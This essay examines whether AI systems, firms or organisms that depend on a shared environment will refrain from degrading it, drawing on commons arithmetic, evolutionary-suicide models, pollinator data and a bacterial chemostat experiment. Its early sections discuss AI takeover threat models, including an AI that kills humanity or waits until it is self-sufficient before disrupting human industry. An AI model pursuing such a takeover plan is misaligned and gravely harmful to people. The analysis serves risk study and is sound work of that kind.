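# Does depending on a shared environment stop competing optimizers from degrading it?

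## The claim that AI systems will protect what they depend on

A large AI model needs data centres, electricity, cooling water and a steady supply of new chips, and at present it needs the people who provide all of these. Some writers argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI would look after the power grids, supply chains and climate that keep it running, because damaging them would be self-defeating. Several of them argue that it would look after human beings for the same reason.

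Biologists and economists have long asked what happens to a resource when several parties need it and each does better by taking more. The claim that AI systems will protect what they depend on is one answer to that question, applied to AI. A fish stock, a power grid and the public web are all *shared environments*, which several users need and none fully controls. The users can be firms, evolving organisms or AI systems. All of these are *optimizers*, meaning that they pursue a goal or that selection favours the successful ones among them. An optimizer shows *restraint* when it takes less from the shared environment, or harms it less, than would be best for it at that moment. In these terms, the hopeful claim is that AI systems will show restraint because they depend on the shared environment.

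### What the advocates argue

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (roughly, that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable), based his version of the claim on the climate. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, predicts that today's AI will give rise to cyborgs, electronic beings thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. Lovelock saw no cause for fear, because the sun is slowly growing hotter and the cyborgs would need organic life, "initially at least", to help keep the planet cool. He therefore expected no war between people and machines: "Gaia will keep the peace." In *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview on the eve of his hundredth birthday, he said the cyborgs would be "obliged to join us" in cooling the planet, in their own interests.

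A more mundane version of the claim is that AI needs people to supply its power and spare parts. In 2022, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a superhuman AI might look like everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. A post published in reply by the research group AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be "suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI), because people run the power plants and make replacements for the countless parts that break. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a handful of key firms in different parts of the world. Engineers at these firms carry much of the necessary skill in their heads and pass it on by apprenticeship.

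AI Impacts grants that an AI could learn to do all this itself, but an AI that had never tried would be risking its existence on untested skills. People would also notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice a hidden intention. Enslaving or persuading the necessary experts would be hard too, since the AI would need all of them and they live all over the world. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, which give it a reason to survive. An AI without such goals might not mind destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

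People still make this argument. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time for anyone, and complains that writers on AI risk treat the physical world as a chessboard on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win. Live Science published a popular version of the argument: many people already build server farms, chip plants and power stations, so why would a superintelligence get rid of them?

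Another version is the "parable of the bees", set in 10,000 BC. The most learned bees worry that *Homo sapiens*, whose powers are growing, might one day wipe them out. Their worry is reasonable, but it overlooks pollination, a service that people cannot easily replace. Once people understand this, they have a selfish reason to keep bees alive and even to protect them. Advanced AI may depend on humans in a similar way and so have the same kind of reason to protect them.

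Davey Morse's *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* goes furthest, because it drops the assumption that AI needs human workers. Morse supposes that a superintelligence can procure its own resources, and that natural selection will shape AI systems more than their designers do, favouring those that try to survive. How such a system treats people then depends on where it draws the boundary of itself. If it includes only its own code and hardware, people are raw material or a nuisance. But a far-sighted system might include life as a whole, and Morse offers two reasons. Variety helps life survive catastrophes: when the asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, a mix of mammals, birds and reptiles carried life on. And a system that sees striving to persist as its own essence may recognise the same striving in other creatures. Morse calls these intuition pumps, not proofs, and admits that in the short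 run grabbing resources is more advantageous than sharing them. *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a post by the blogger apxhard, gives a more practical argument for a wide boundary: an AI that maps what it must not damage has to include the data centres, then the power and water systems that serve them, then the factories.

### Infrastructure is not the same as people

These arguments conflate two conclusions, that AI would preserve its infrastructure and that it would preserve humans. The second follows from the first only while humans keep the infrastructure running and nothing else can do so equally well.

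Lovelock's argument gives cyborgs more reason to protect forests than people. On his account, organic life as a whole cools the planet. Asked what humans in particular contribute, he told BBC Science Focus that their function lies "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". Cyborgs that think 10,000 times faster would do that intellectual work better. Lovelock expected cyborg scientists to exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. He also allowed that the cyborgs might put up mirrors to replace some of the natural cooling. If they did, this reason to protect forests would last only until the mirrors were ready.

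The supply-chain argument has a different kind of time limit. It stops applying once there is *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI with enough robots, factories and power plants to maintain itself and grow without human labour. People disagree about how soon that could come. AI Impacts accepts this limit, since its post argues against the scenario where an AI kills everyone without first making sure it can replace them. So the argument gives a hostile AI a reason to wait until it is self-sufficient, but no reason to change its plans.

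A small simulation by jmkorhonen, in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, illustrates why timing matters. It tracks human industry, machine industry and working computers. Human industry regrows after damage but shrinks when the AI disrupts it. Machine industry wears out, but grows faster the more computers and industrial support it has. The stock of working computers moves gradually towards the level the two industries can jointly support. If the AI disrupts human industry while machine industry is still small, the computers fail along with the human economy and both sides collapse. At the highest setting of a control called "strategic delay", the AI disrupts human industry only once machine industry has matured. The numbers are illustrative and the model cannot forecast anything. The data centres survive both in runs where human industry persists and in runs where machines can do without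 it, and the phrase "AI will protect what it depends on" does not distinguish these outcomes.

Fiction about AI takeover often follows this pattern. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kaveh attacks as physically unrealistic, the AI kills humanity in 2030 because people obstruct its plan of "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Nothing in that story harms the infrastructure. The essay *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that waste heat alone might make an Earth covered in data centres and power plants too hot for people, the opposite of Lovelock's cool planet. Morse's point about insurance against catastrophe supports keeping a variety of living things, but it less clearly supports keeping eight billion humans.

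### The arithmetic of a commons

Even the modest conclusion that AI systems would preserve their infrastructure does not follow from their dependence on it, because most of what they depend on has many users.

*Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin, is the classic statement of the difficulty. Hardin took the idea from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A *commons* is a resource that many can use, but whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Hardin's example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The extra animal also overgrazes the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his own part is "only a fraction of – 1". Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Pollution works the same way, except that a factory puts something into the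 commons instead of taking something out. Its share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning up. Hardin was writing about population growth and used the pasture to argue against the freedom to have children, but the arithmetic does not depend on that conclusion.

It takes one line to state in general. Let *N* equal users share an environment, and let some act bring its taker a gain *b* while doing total damage *C*, which falls equally on everyone. The taker's *cost share*, the part of the damage that falls on the one who causes it, is *C*/*N*. The act pays whenever

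*b* > *C*/*N*.

The act benefits the group only if *b* > *C*. When *b* falls between those two limits, the act leaves the individual better off but the group worse off.

Suppose ten users share an environment, and each can take an action that gains them 3 but does 20 in damage, split equally among all users. A user who acts alone nets 3 − 2 = +1, while each of the other nine loses 2. If all ten act, each ends at 3 − 20 = −17. A user who refrains while the other nine act ends at −18, so holding back alone is still worse than acting. With only six users, each bears 20/6, or about 3.3, of the damage from an action, which is more than the gain of 3. With seven, the share is about 2.9, so acting still benefits the user who does it.

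The supply-chain argument, as AI Impacts presents it, assumes that a single AI decides the fate of the whole system. With a single user, *N* is 1, so that user bears the full loss of 20 and self-interest does protect the environment. But each of ten rival AI systems, or of ten companies running them, could understand that it needs the grid and still find that it gains by straining the grid further.

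The calculation makes simplifying assumptions. Users differ in size, and a larger user bears a larger share of the damage it causes. Damage may also arrive suddenly once a threshold is passed, so an act that does little harm today could destroy the environment later.

### Why competition makes it worse

So far each user has cared about its own total, or *absolute success*. Many optimizers face the harsher test of *relative success*, which is their position compared with competitors. A firm may lose its market to a rival that grew faster, and an organism's line dies out if its neighbours leave more descendants.

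Equally shared damage does not affect relative success. In the example with ten users, the taker ends at +1 and each rival at −2, a lead of 3. If the damage rises from 20 to 2,000, the taker ends at −197 and each rival at −200, so the lead is still 3. In general, the taker ends at *b* − *C*/*N* and each rival at −*C*/*N*, so the lead is *b*, however large the damage *C* is.

| Users sharing the damage of 20 | Damage borne by each | Taker's net result | Taker's lead over each rival |
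|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −17 | no rivals |
| 2 | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.9 | +0.1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | +2.8 | 3 |

In the row for two users, an optimizer that wants the best result for itself leaves the environment alone, because it would lose 7 by degrading it. An optimizer that only has to beat its rival degrades the environment anyway, because the rival would lose 10. Having few users therefore protects the environment under absolute success but not under relative success.

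The damage cancels out only if it harms everyone equally. If the taker damages its own part of the environment more than its neighbours' parts, its lead shrinks, and the lead disappears once the extra harm to itself reaches 3. The lead that remains when damage is equal is an especially serious problem for Morse's proposal, under which selection among competing AI systems decides which kind survives, because such selection favours the system with the lead.

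### Three routes to restraint

Dependence could still lead to restraint in three ways: through foresight, selection or enforcement.

Most of the advocates have foresight in mind, where the user predicts the damage and holds back. But a better prediction by itself only corrects the user's estimate of *C*. In the example with ten users, everyone already knows that *C* is 20, and the act still nets +1. Foresight helps when the user had underestimated the damage, when it bears most of the damage itself, or when it expects others to follow its lead. In the last case, the choice is between nobody acting (0 each) and everybody acting (−17 each). In all three cases, foresight helps only if the user cares about distant losses.

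Within a single shared environment, selection favours users that take more, because they always do better than their restrained neighbours. Selection can favour restraint, even among users that don't understand why it matters, if there are many separate environments. Groups that take too much then ruin their own environment, and restrained groups replace them. This has to happen faster than users that take more spread from one group to the next. One reader of Morse's essay objected that selection between individuals usually runs faster than selection between groups.

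Enforcement means that somebody changes the payoffs. In the example with ten users, a reliable fine of more than 1 stops the act. If the users care about relative success, the fine has to exceed 3, because it must cancel the lead gained from the act. Hardin favored enforcement, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and gave taxes and parking meters as examples. Property is also a form of enforcement. A fence makes one owner bear all the damage, but law or force has to keep the others out, and the air is hard to fence. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience. He argued that, without enforcement, those who heed the appeal take less, while those who ignore it prosper and leave more successors, by inheritance or by teaching, until the conscientious disappear.

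Fisheries, bacteria, farm pests, viruses, laboratory games and the first years of large-scale AI all provide tests of these routes. The bees already provide one, because the parable includes a prediction about them.

### What happened to the bees

People know that they depend on pollinators. *Summary for policymakers of the assessment report* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and colleagues, 2016), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, attributes 5 to 8 per cent of world crop production directly to animal pollination. That share has a market value of $235 billion to $577 billion a year. The dependence has grown, with output of crops that need pollinators rising by 300 per cent in five decades.

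The parable holds up well for bees in hives. Phiri, Fèvre and Hidano (2022), in *Uptrend in global managed honey bee colonies and production*, found that the number of managed colonies worldwide rose 85 per cent between 1961 and 2017. By 2021 there were about 101.6 million, according to a United Nations estimate reproduced by Human Progress. Some European countries and North America lost hives over the longer term, but recent counts there have risen. Eurostat's *Bee-utiful growth* (2026) put the number of hives on EU farms at 9.4 million in 2023, 16 per cent more than in 2020. Fortune (2024) reported a record 3.8 million colonies in the United States, thanks partly to tax breaks for beekeepers and farmers' demand for pollination.

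Wild pollinators, by contrast, have declined in north-west Europe and North America, according to Potts and colleagues, who had too little data to judge most other regions. IUCN's *Mounting risks threaten survival of wild European pollinators* (2025) classed at least 172 of 1,928 European wild bee species as threatened, up from 77 in 2014. Some of that rise must reflect better knowledge, because in 2014 assessors lacked the data to classify 57 per cent of the species. In North America, NatureServe's *Over One-Fifth of Native North American Pollinators at Elevated Risk of Extinction* found 22.6 per cent of nearly 1,600 species at elevated risk, and 34.7 per cent of the native bees among them.

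The western honeybee lives both in hives and in hollow trees. *Wild Honey Bees Receive New IUCN Red List Status* (Honey Bee Watch, 2025) announced that the species' wild populations in the EU are now listed as Endangered, even as managed colonies increase. Ownership partly explains this difference, which the usefulness of the species cannot. A beekeeper who loses a hive bears the loss, whereas a farmer who ploughs up a flowering meadow or sprays a field keeps the gain and shares the loss of wild bees with every neighbour. IUCN names habitat loss as the main threat to Europe's wild bees and intensive farming as one of its causes, so some of the damage comes from an industry that needs pollination.

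Apart from having owners, managed bees differ from most wild species because beekeepers can replace a dead colony by splitting a living one in two. Commercial beekeepers in the United States lost an average of 62 per cent of their colonies between June 2024 and March 2025, according to Honey Bee Watch. Beekeepers acting in their own interest have preserved a stock of hives by constantly replacing lost colonies, and those hives may make things worse for wild pollinators. People who take comfort from the parable would have to hope that humans end up in the position of hive bees, and those who tell it accept that an AI's care for humans might resemble domestication.

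Knowing that wild bees are valuable has not protected them so far, and European governments have turned to enforcement. The EU's pollinator plan, revised in 2023, aims to reverse the decline of pollinators by 2030. A regulation on restoring nature now supports an EU-wide system for monitoring them.

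## Evolutionary suicide in mathematical models

People can foresee the loss of wild bees and pass laws to prevent it, but natural selection alone determines whether an evolving population spares what it lives on. Darwin was confident of a good result because he believed that selection "acts solely by and for the good of each". *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) quotes that line as a belief that evolutionary theory has long since abandoned.

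The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave trees as a counterexample in 1932. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so selection favours height. But wood takes energy that could have gone into seeds, and once every tree is taller, none gets more light than before. In *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) argue that the trees then produce fewer seeds, may take longer to mature, and could eventually die out. *Evolutionary suicide* is extinction that results from traits natural selection favoured in individuals.

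### The invasion test

Most research on the subject uses adaptive dynamics, a method that follows evolution one small mutation at a time. The modeller starts with a population in which every individual has the same trait, such as feeding speed, and lets its numbers settle to an equilibrium. The modeller then adds a few mutants with a slightly different trait and calculates how fast they multiply under the conditions the residents have created. If this rate, the *invasion fitness*, is positive, the mutants spread and normally replace the residents. Once the population settles to a new equilibrium, the modeller repeats the calculation with another mutant.

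Because the mutants are so few, the calculation treats their effect on the shared environment as zero, along with the share of the harm that falls on them. Whether the trait spreads therefore doesn't depend on the state of the environment once everyone carries it. A population can go through a long series of changes, each of which benefits the individual at the time, and end up unable to survive. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe the last step, in which mutants that could not survive on their own multiply while the residents are still common, displace them, and then die out.

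Nguyen and Vural (2021), in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, caution that the method applies only to well-mixed populations that reproduce asexually and seldom mutate. Sexual reproduction changes the details more than the outcome. According to Dieckmann and Ferrière, a sexual population may run short of genetic variation as it nears the point of extinction, which slows its evolution but does not stop it while mutations keep arising. If individuals vary widely, the population can also remain near that point for a time, because the most extreme individuals fail first and reduce crowding for the rest.

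### A consumer and its resource

A small model shows how this can happen to a population that depends completely on one resource. Let *R* be the amount of the resource and *N* the number of consumers.

rate of change of *R* = *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*)(*R*/*A* − 1) − *aRN*

rate of change of *N* = *eaRN* − *mN*

Without consumers, the resource settles at the level *K*. It also has a *collapse threshold*, *A*, below which it shrinks even if nothing eats it. Animals that become too scarce to find mates have such a threshold, and biologists call the disadvantage of being scarce an Allee effect. The parameter *r* sets how fast the resource grows. Each consumer eats only this resource, attacks it at rate *a*, turns what it eats into offspring with efficiency *e*, and dies at rate *m*.

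Consumer numbers hold steady when births equal deaths, that is, when *eaR* = *m*. So the consumers hold the resource at the level

*R*∗ = *m*/(*ea*).

With *K* = 100, *A* = 20 and *m* = *e* = 0.1, *R*∗ equals 1/*a*. Residents with an attack rate of 0.0125 hold the resource at 80. A mutant with an attack rate of 0.013 then grows at 0.1 × 0.013 × 80 − 0.1 = 0.004 per unit of time, so it spreads. Once the mutants take over, the resource falls to about 77. At that level the old type shrinks at about 0.004 per unit of time, so it cannot return.

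The same holds at every later step. A mutant with attack rate *a*′ grows at *m*(*a*′/*a* − 1), which is positive whenever *a*′ is greater than *a*. This rate does not depend on *K* or *A*, even though they determine how far the consumers can safely draw the resource down.

| Attack rate *a* | Resource level *R*∗ | Consumers at equilibrium (with *r* = 1) | Condition of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
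| 0.0111 | 90 | 31.5 | stable |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 48 | stable |
| 0.0143 | 70 | 52.5 | stable |
| 0.0167 | 60 | 48 | limit of stability |
| 0.0200 | 50 | 37.5 | unstable |
| 0.0500 | 20 | 0 | none left |

The consumer population is largest when the resource is at about 70. Selection continues past that point because the test compares a mutant with its neighbours and does not depend on the size of the population.

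Each unit of the resource grows fastest at 60, halfway between the threshold and *K*. Above 60, a small dip in the resource makes the remaining units grow faster, which corrects the dip. Below 60, a dip makes them grow more slowly, so it deepens, and the consumers go through booms and busts. Selection still favors higher attack rates during these cycles, because the residents' births and deaths balance over a full cycle, which keeps the average resource level at *m*/(*ea*). Eventually a bust takes the resource below 20, after which it can only shrink, and the consumers starve. This happens at the latest when *R*∗ reaches 20.

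### A private cost of greed

Now suppose that consumers who attack harder also die sooner, perhaps because they expose themselves to predators. Let the death rate be *m* = 0.1 + *ca*², where *c* sets how steeply the cost rises. The resource level at which a type of consumer can just hold its own becomes

*R*∗ = 1/*a* + 10*ca*.

A mutant spreads whenever its *R*∗ is lower than the resource level that the residents maintain. Selection therefore stops at the attack rate that minimizes *R*∗, which is *a* = 1/√(10*c*). The resource level is then 2√(10*c*).

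With *c* = 160, selection stops at an attack rate of 0.025 and a resource level of 80, safely above 60. Mutants with a higher attack rate die too fast to spread, and those with a lower one eat too little. With *c* = 10, the lowest possible *R*∗ is 20, right at the collapse threshold, and the population destroys itself before reaching it. The outcome changes at *c* = 90. In both cases the rising attack rate would double the death rate by the time selection stopped, so the outcome depends on how much of that increase comes before the resource falls to 60. With *c* = 10, the death rate has risen by only about 3 per cent at that point.

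The consumers depend wholly on the resource in both cases, so their dependence cannot explain why one population survives. The difference comes from a penalty that falls only on the greedy individual. Nothing adjusts this penalty to the needs of the resource, so a population with *c* = 160 survives because its predators happen to impose a sufficient one. Parvinen and Dieckmann also name a penalty for harvesting as the simplest natural safeguard in a similar model.

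The type with the lowest *R*∗ wins as a general rule, which ecologists associate with David Tilman. When one resource limits several consumers, the type that can maintain its population at the lowest resource level excludes all the others, because it keeps the resource too scarce for them. This most efficient consumer "may indeed be too efficient", as Parvinen and Dieckmann put it. It can live in the worst conditions, but it also produces those conditions, and the resource may be unable to survive in them.

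### Why the collapse is usually sudden

Without a collapse threshold, the same greed reduces the number of consumers more gradually. If the resource in the worked model grows at *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) and greedier consumers bear no individual penalty, selection still favours every increase in the attack rate. The equilibrium number of consumers falls from 25 at an attack rate of 0.02 to 9 at 0.1 and about 1 at 1, but in the equations it never reaches zero.

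Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams found this pattern in 1994 in a model of competition between large and small individuals. Large ones win contests, but the environment can support fewer of them. If the advantage of size is big enough and its drawbacks small enough, body size keeps increasing and the population keeps shrinking. Matsuda and Abrams called this runaway evolution to self-extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière classify it as evolutionary deterioration, because the last few individuals die out only through bad luck, such as a run of poor years.

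Evolutionary suicide in the strict sense usually requires a population to lose its equilibrium abruptly, while it is still sizeable. Dieckmann and Ferrière explain why by considering a population that would instead shrink smoothly to nothing as some trait increased. Near extinction, its members would be so sparse that they hardly competed, and a mutant's success would depend on how well it grew in a nearly empty environment. Mutants with slightly less of the trait would grow better there, so selection would reverse and lead the population away from extinction. If the equilibrium disappears at a threshold, however, the population stays crowded and competition continues to favor the harmful trait until the collapse.

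Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out exactly when selection drives a population to extinction. This can happen even in simple models that ignore age and location, but not in one standard family of models with age groups. For it to happen, a mutant's growth must depend directly on the residents' trait as well as on the state of the environment. Contests decided by size meet this condition because the benefit of being large depends on how large the others are.

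The consumers in the worked model do not meet this condition, because the residents affect a mutant only through the level of *R*. Parvinen and Dieckmann resolved this apparent conflict twelve years later. The earlier condition applies where a stable equilibrium meets the unstable equilibrium that separates recovery from collapse, and both disappear. Populations that cycle can die out in another way.

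Their main example is another model of consumers and a resource with a collapse threshold, in two versions. When the consumers also harm one another directly, the system is stable at a harvesting intensity of 3, and the two equilibria meet and vanish at 4.28. When the consumers affect one another only through the resource, as in the worked model, the equilibrium is stable up to an intensity of about 0.222. Above that, the populations cycle, and at 0.2238, less than 1 per cent higher, the cycles end in extinction.

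The two routes also give different warnings. In the first, both populations decline steadily before the collapse. In the second, the warning is a change in their fluctuations, which an observer could easily mistake for ordinary good and bad years.

### Traits other than greed

Prey can also ruin their own population by evolving to be too cautious, a case Matsuda and Abrams considered in a second model from 1994. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) explains the mechanism. Prey that forage more have more young but meet more predators. Predators need time to eat what they catch, so when they catch a lot, they hunt less and each prey animal is safer. When prey hide more, predators spend more time searching. This raises the risk to any animal still foraging, which favours hiding even more. Births fall, the prey become scarcer and lose their safety in numbers, and at some point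 the population crashes.

Prey can evolve to extinction under predation only if the predators have something else to eat. Predators that live on this prey alone decline along with it, so predation eases before the prey dies out. Vitale and Kisdi added a second prey species and found that a predator that depends only partly on the first species can still cause it to evolve to extinction. They also found that the first species can evolve in a way that allows the second to become established. The second species then feeds the predators, and the first can evolve to extinction.

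A population can also die out because its members contribute too little. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model by Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann in which a species lives in many separate patches and needs migrants to keep small local groups going. Migration is dangerous, so selection favours staying at home, and the species dies out when too few individuals leave. Soil microbes release enzymes that break down dead matter, and the food this frees is a *public good*, something that takes resources to produce and also benefits those who did not contribute. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, a mutant that makes less enzyme always grows faster within a single isolated site, so selection reduces production there until the microbes starve.

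Bernhard, Grognard and colleagues (2010), in *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants*, modeled consumers that divide each season between feeding and laying eggs, on food that does not regrow until the season ends. The schedule that yields the most eggs for the whole population includes a period of part-time feeding, which saves food for later. In a population that follows this schedule, a rare mutant that feeds full-time during that period lays more eggs than the others. The schedule that no mutant can beat saves less food, and in the model it always leads to the consumers' extinction over successive seasons, whereas the cooperative schedule can allow consumers and food to coexist.

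When many species interact, one species' adaptation may drive a different species extinct. Nguyen and Vural derived formulas for the order in which species die out as their effects on one another change, and tested them on simulated communities of 100 species. Extrapolating each species' initial decline identified the first to die out only 54 per cent of the time, because many species start crashing at around the same time and changes elsewhere in the community can speed up a slow decline. Adding a second round of indirect effects raised the figure to 93 per cent. The interactions were random numbers, so these results test the formulas but provide little evidence of how often real communities lose species this way.

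### Dormancy as a safeguard

Many bacteria can go dormant until conditions improve. Dormancy might protect a population from its own evolution, and a comparison between related models gives some support to this idea. *Stochastic analysis of emergence of evolutionary cyclic behavior in population dynamics* (Champagnat, Méléard and Tran, 2019) models bacteria that pass genes directly to one another, which allows a gene to spread even if it lowers the birth rate of its carriers. Some of the simulations ended in evolutionary suicide. In others, small groups with better traits survived and repopulated the environment, and the cycle began again.

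Blath, Paul and Tóbiás (2023), in *A stochastic adaptive dynamics model for bacterial populations*, added dormancy and no longer observed suicide. They conjecture, but have not proved, that dormancy makes it impossible. They base this on how they built the model, in which only bacteria that can become dormant can have a birth rate too low to survive. Gene transfer alone never lowers the birth rate below two per unit of time, while the natural death rate is one. The absence of suicide may therefore be due as much to this modelling choice as to dormancy. Even so, in some of their examples the whole population repeatedly shrank to a tiny fraction of its normal size.

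An earlier model without gene transfer, in *Invasion and fixation of microbial dormancy traits under competitive pressure* (2019), rules out evolutionary suicide for a simpler reason. Its mutants can eliminate the residents only if they can survive on their own.

Selection can also make a population safer. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* describes organisms that evolve rules for choosing where to settle. These rules usually spread individuals more evenly and reduce fluctuations in population size, but they occasionally cause extinction in populations with a strong Allee effect.

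### The lack of cases from the wild

Biologists have found evolutionary suicide in many models but can rarely trace an extinction in nature to it. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that empirical researchers have given it little attention, and cites just two exceptions, one of them a 2005 paper by Rankin and López-Sepulcre. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the models leave out whatever prevents evolutionary suicide in nature. It is also puzzling that life has lasted so long if selection ruins populations so easily.

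Defenders of the theory reply that a population that destroyed itself leaves little evidence of how it did so. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that the fossil record contains an enormous number of extinct species, and that it is hard to tell whether any of them died out through evolutionary suicide. Fossils may show that a species grew larger before it vanished, but they seldom show whether competition drove the growth, or whether a change in climate would have killed the species anyway. This explains why evidence would be scarce even if evolutionary suicide were common, but it gives no reason to think it is common.

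To explain why life persists, Parvinen and Dieckmann list several things besides private costs that can stop evolutionary suicide. Neighbours may be close relatives, so that selfishness harms copies of the same genes. Populations scattered over many places may escape a local disaster. A second trait may evolve to check the first, as when females evolve resistance to males whose harassment would otherwise wipe out the population. Populations without such protection would have disappeared, leaving biologists today to study the survivors. Restraint among living species is therefore weak evidence that selection generally produces it. Laboratory experiments avoid this bias because researchers can also watch the populations that die out.

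## Bacterial populations destroyed by members that do not contribute

Bacteria suit such experiments because a population can go through more than thirty generations in eight days and researchers can choose its starting strains. The best-documented collapse involves *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can live on protein but has to digest it outside its cells.

The cells release enzymes that cut protein into pieces small enough to absorb. The enzymes drift through the liquid, and any nearby cell can absorb the pieces, so the enzymes are a public good. Normal cells make them only when chemical signals from their neighbours indicate that the population is dense, a system called quorum sensing. Mutants without a working *lasR* gene do not respond to the signals, so they never start making the enzymes. They cannot grow on protein by themselves, but they do well among cells that digest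 it for them. Biologists call such a cell a *cheat*, meaning only that it uses a public good without producing it.

In an ordinary flask, cheats can slow or stop a population's growth, but the population does not collapse because the cells remain in the flask. In a chemostat, a pump feeds fresh medium into a stirred vessel while an equal volume of culture flows out, carrying away cells and enzyme. If the cells divide too slowly to replace these losses, the population disappears, much as a wild population does when deaths outnumber births.

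### The theorem

In *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017) worked out what should happen when producers and cheats share such a vessel. Let *S* be the undigested protein, *P* the digested food, *E* the enzyme, *X* the producers and *Y* the cheats.

rate of change of *S* = *D*(*S*₀ − *S*) − *G*(*E*, *S*)

rate of change of *P* = *G*(*E*, *S*) − (*X* + *Y*)*F*(*P*)/*γ* − *DP*

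rate of change of *E* = (1 − *q*)*XF*(*P*) − *DE*

rate of change of *X* = *X*(*qF*(*P*) − *D*)

rate of change of *Y* = *Y*(*F*(*P*) − *D*)

The pump replaces a fraction *D* of the vessel's contents per unit of time with medium that contains protein at concentration *S*₀. Digestion runs at rate *G*, which is zero if either enzyme or protein is missing. *F*(*P*) is the growth rate that the available food allows, and *γ* converts food eaten into growth. Cheats put everything they eat into growth, while producers put in only the share *q* and use the rest to make enzyme.

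Both types lose cells to the outflow at the same rate and eat the same food, so the ratio of producers to cheats shrinks at the rate (1 − *q*)*F*(*P*). This ratio can never rise, and it falls as long as food remains.

The cheats die out too. If they survived indefinitely, their growth would have to match the outflow on average, so *F*(*P*) would average *D*. Producers grow at only *q* times that rate, so they would dwindle towards nothing. The enzyme would then wash out with too few producers to replace it, digestion would stop, and the cheats would starve, which contradicts the assumption. The producers cannot outlast the cheats either, because the ratio of producers to cheats only falls.

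The simulation published with the proof uses *q* = 0.8 and *D* = 1. Producers on their own settle where *F*(*P*) is 1.25, since 80 per cent of that replaces their losses. A rare cheat in the same vessel grows at 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 per unit of time. As cheats multiply, they reduce the food towards the level where *F*(*P*) is 1, at which producers shrink at a rate of 0.2. As in the consumer model of evolutionary suicide, the type that can live on the least food wins, but in the chemostat the food exists only while the producers do.

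The theorem holds for any initial number of cheats, however small. It also holds if digestion takes several chemical steps, and if the flow and the protein supply fluctuate between fixed positive limits. A second theorem covers producers alone under constant conditions. They wash out under some vessel settings, whatever their starting numbers. Under others, they persist if they begin with enough cells, enzyme or digested food, and wash out otherwise.

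The proof assumes that the culture is perfectly mixed and that the two types differ only in the resources they devote to making enzyme. Schuster and colleagues knew of no experiment that had shown such a collapse in a continuous-flow culture.

### The experiment

Seven years later, in *Putting theory to the test*, three members of the same research group grew *P. aeruginosa* on gelatin, a protein, as its only source of carbon (Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, 2024). Grown separately in flasks, normal cells rose from an optical density, a measure of cloudiness, of 0.05 to about 0.8, while the *lasR* mutant stayed near 0.05. In a mixed flask, the mutant's share of the population rose from 1 to 4.3 per cent within 36 hours. The mutant therefore met the definition of a cheat, since it could not grow on gelatin by itself but outgrew the cells that fed it.

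The chemostat held 100 millilitres and received 12 millilitres of medium an hour, so cells had to double every 5.8 hours to keep their numbers up. Each culture first grew with the pump off, for about 32 hours if it was pure and 49 to 56 hours if it was mixed. The pump then ran for about eight days.

| Starting culture | Vessels | Density at the end | Cheats at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers only | 2 | about 0.30 | 3% and 5% |
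| 10% cheats | 3 | below detection | about 80% |
| 10% cheats | 1 | about 0.05 | a low share, after an earlier rise |

The pure cultures dipped when the pump started and then held steady. All four mixed cultures declined, three of them to below the detection limit of about 0.001. At that limit the vessel still holds roughly 100 million cells, so the experiment showed a fall of about 300-fold relative to the pure cultures, but not that every cell died. The pure cultures contained no detectable cheats when the pump started, but mutation had produced a few per cent by the end. If the theorem applies to them, a longer run would have ended the same way.

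Lynn and colleagues fitted a more detailed model, in which producers stop making enzyme once they become too sparse to sense one another. The cheats then lose their growth advantage, so their share of the population stops rising and both types wash out together. The model matched the population densities well and explained why the cheats levelled off short of 100 per cent, but it predicted fewer cheats than the three collapsing vessels contained.

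New mutations seem to account for the difference. The researchers took three cheats from each of those vessels at the end and grew them with producers. Eight of the nine did significantly better than the original mutant. The collapse began as soon as the pump started, and the model reproduces it without these new mutants, so they did not cause it. In the fourth vessel, a faster-growing producer may have evolved, although nobody isolated one. It would have gained little by then, because the density had fallen below the level at which producers switch on the enzyme.

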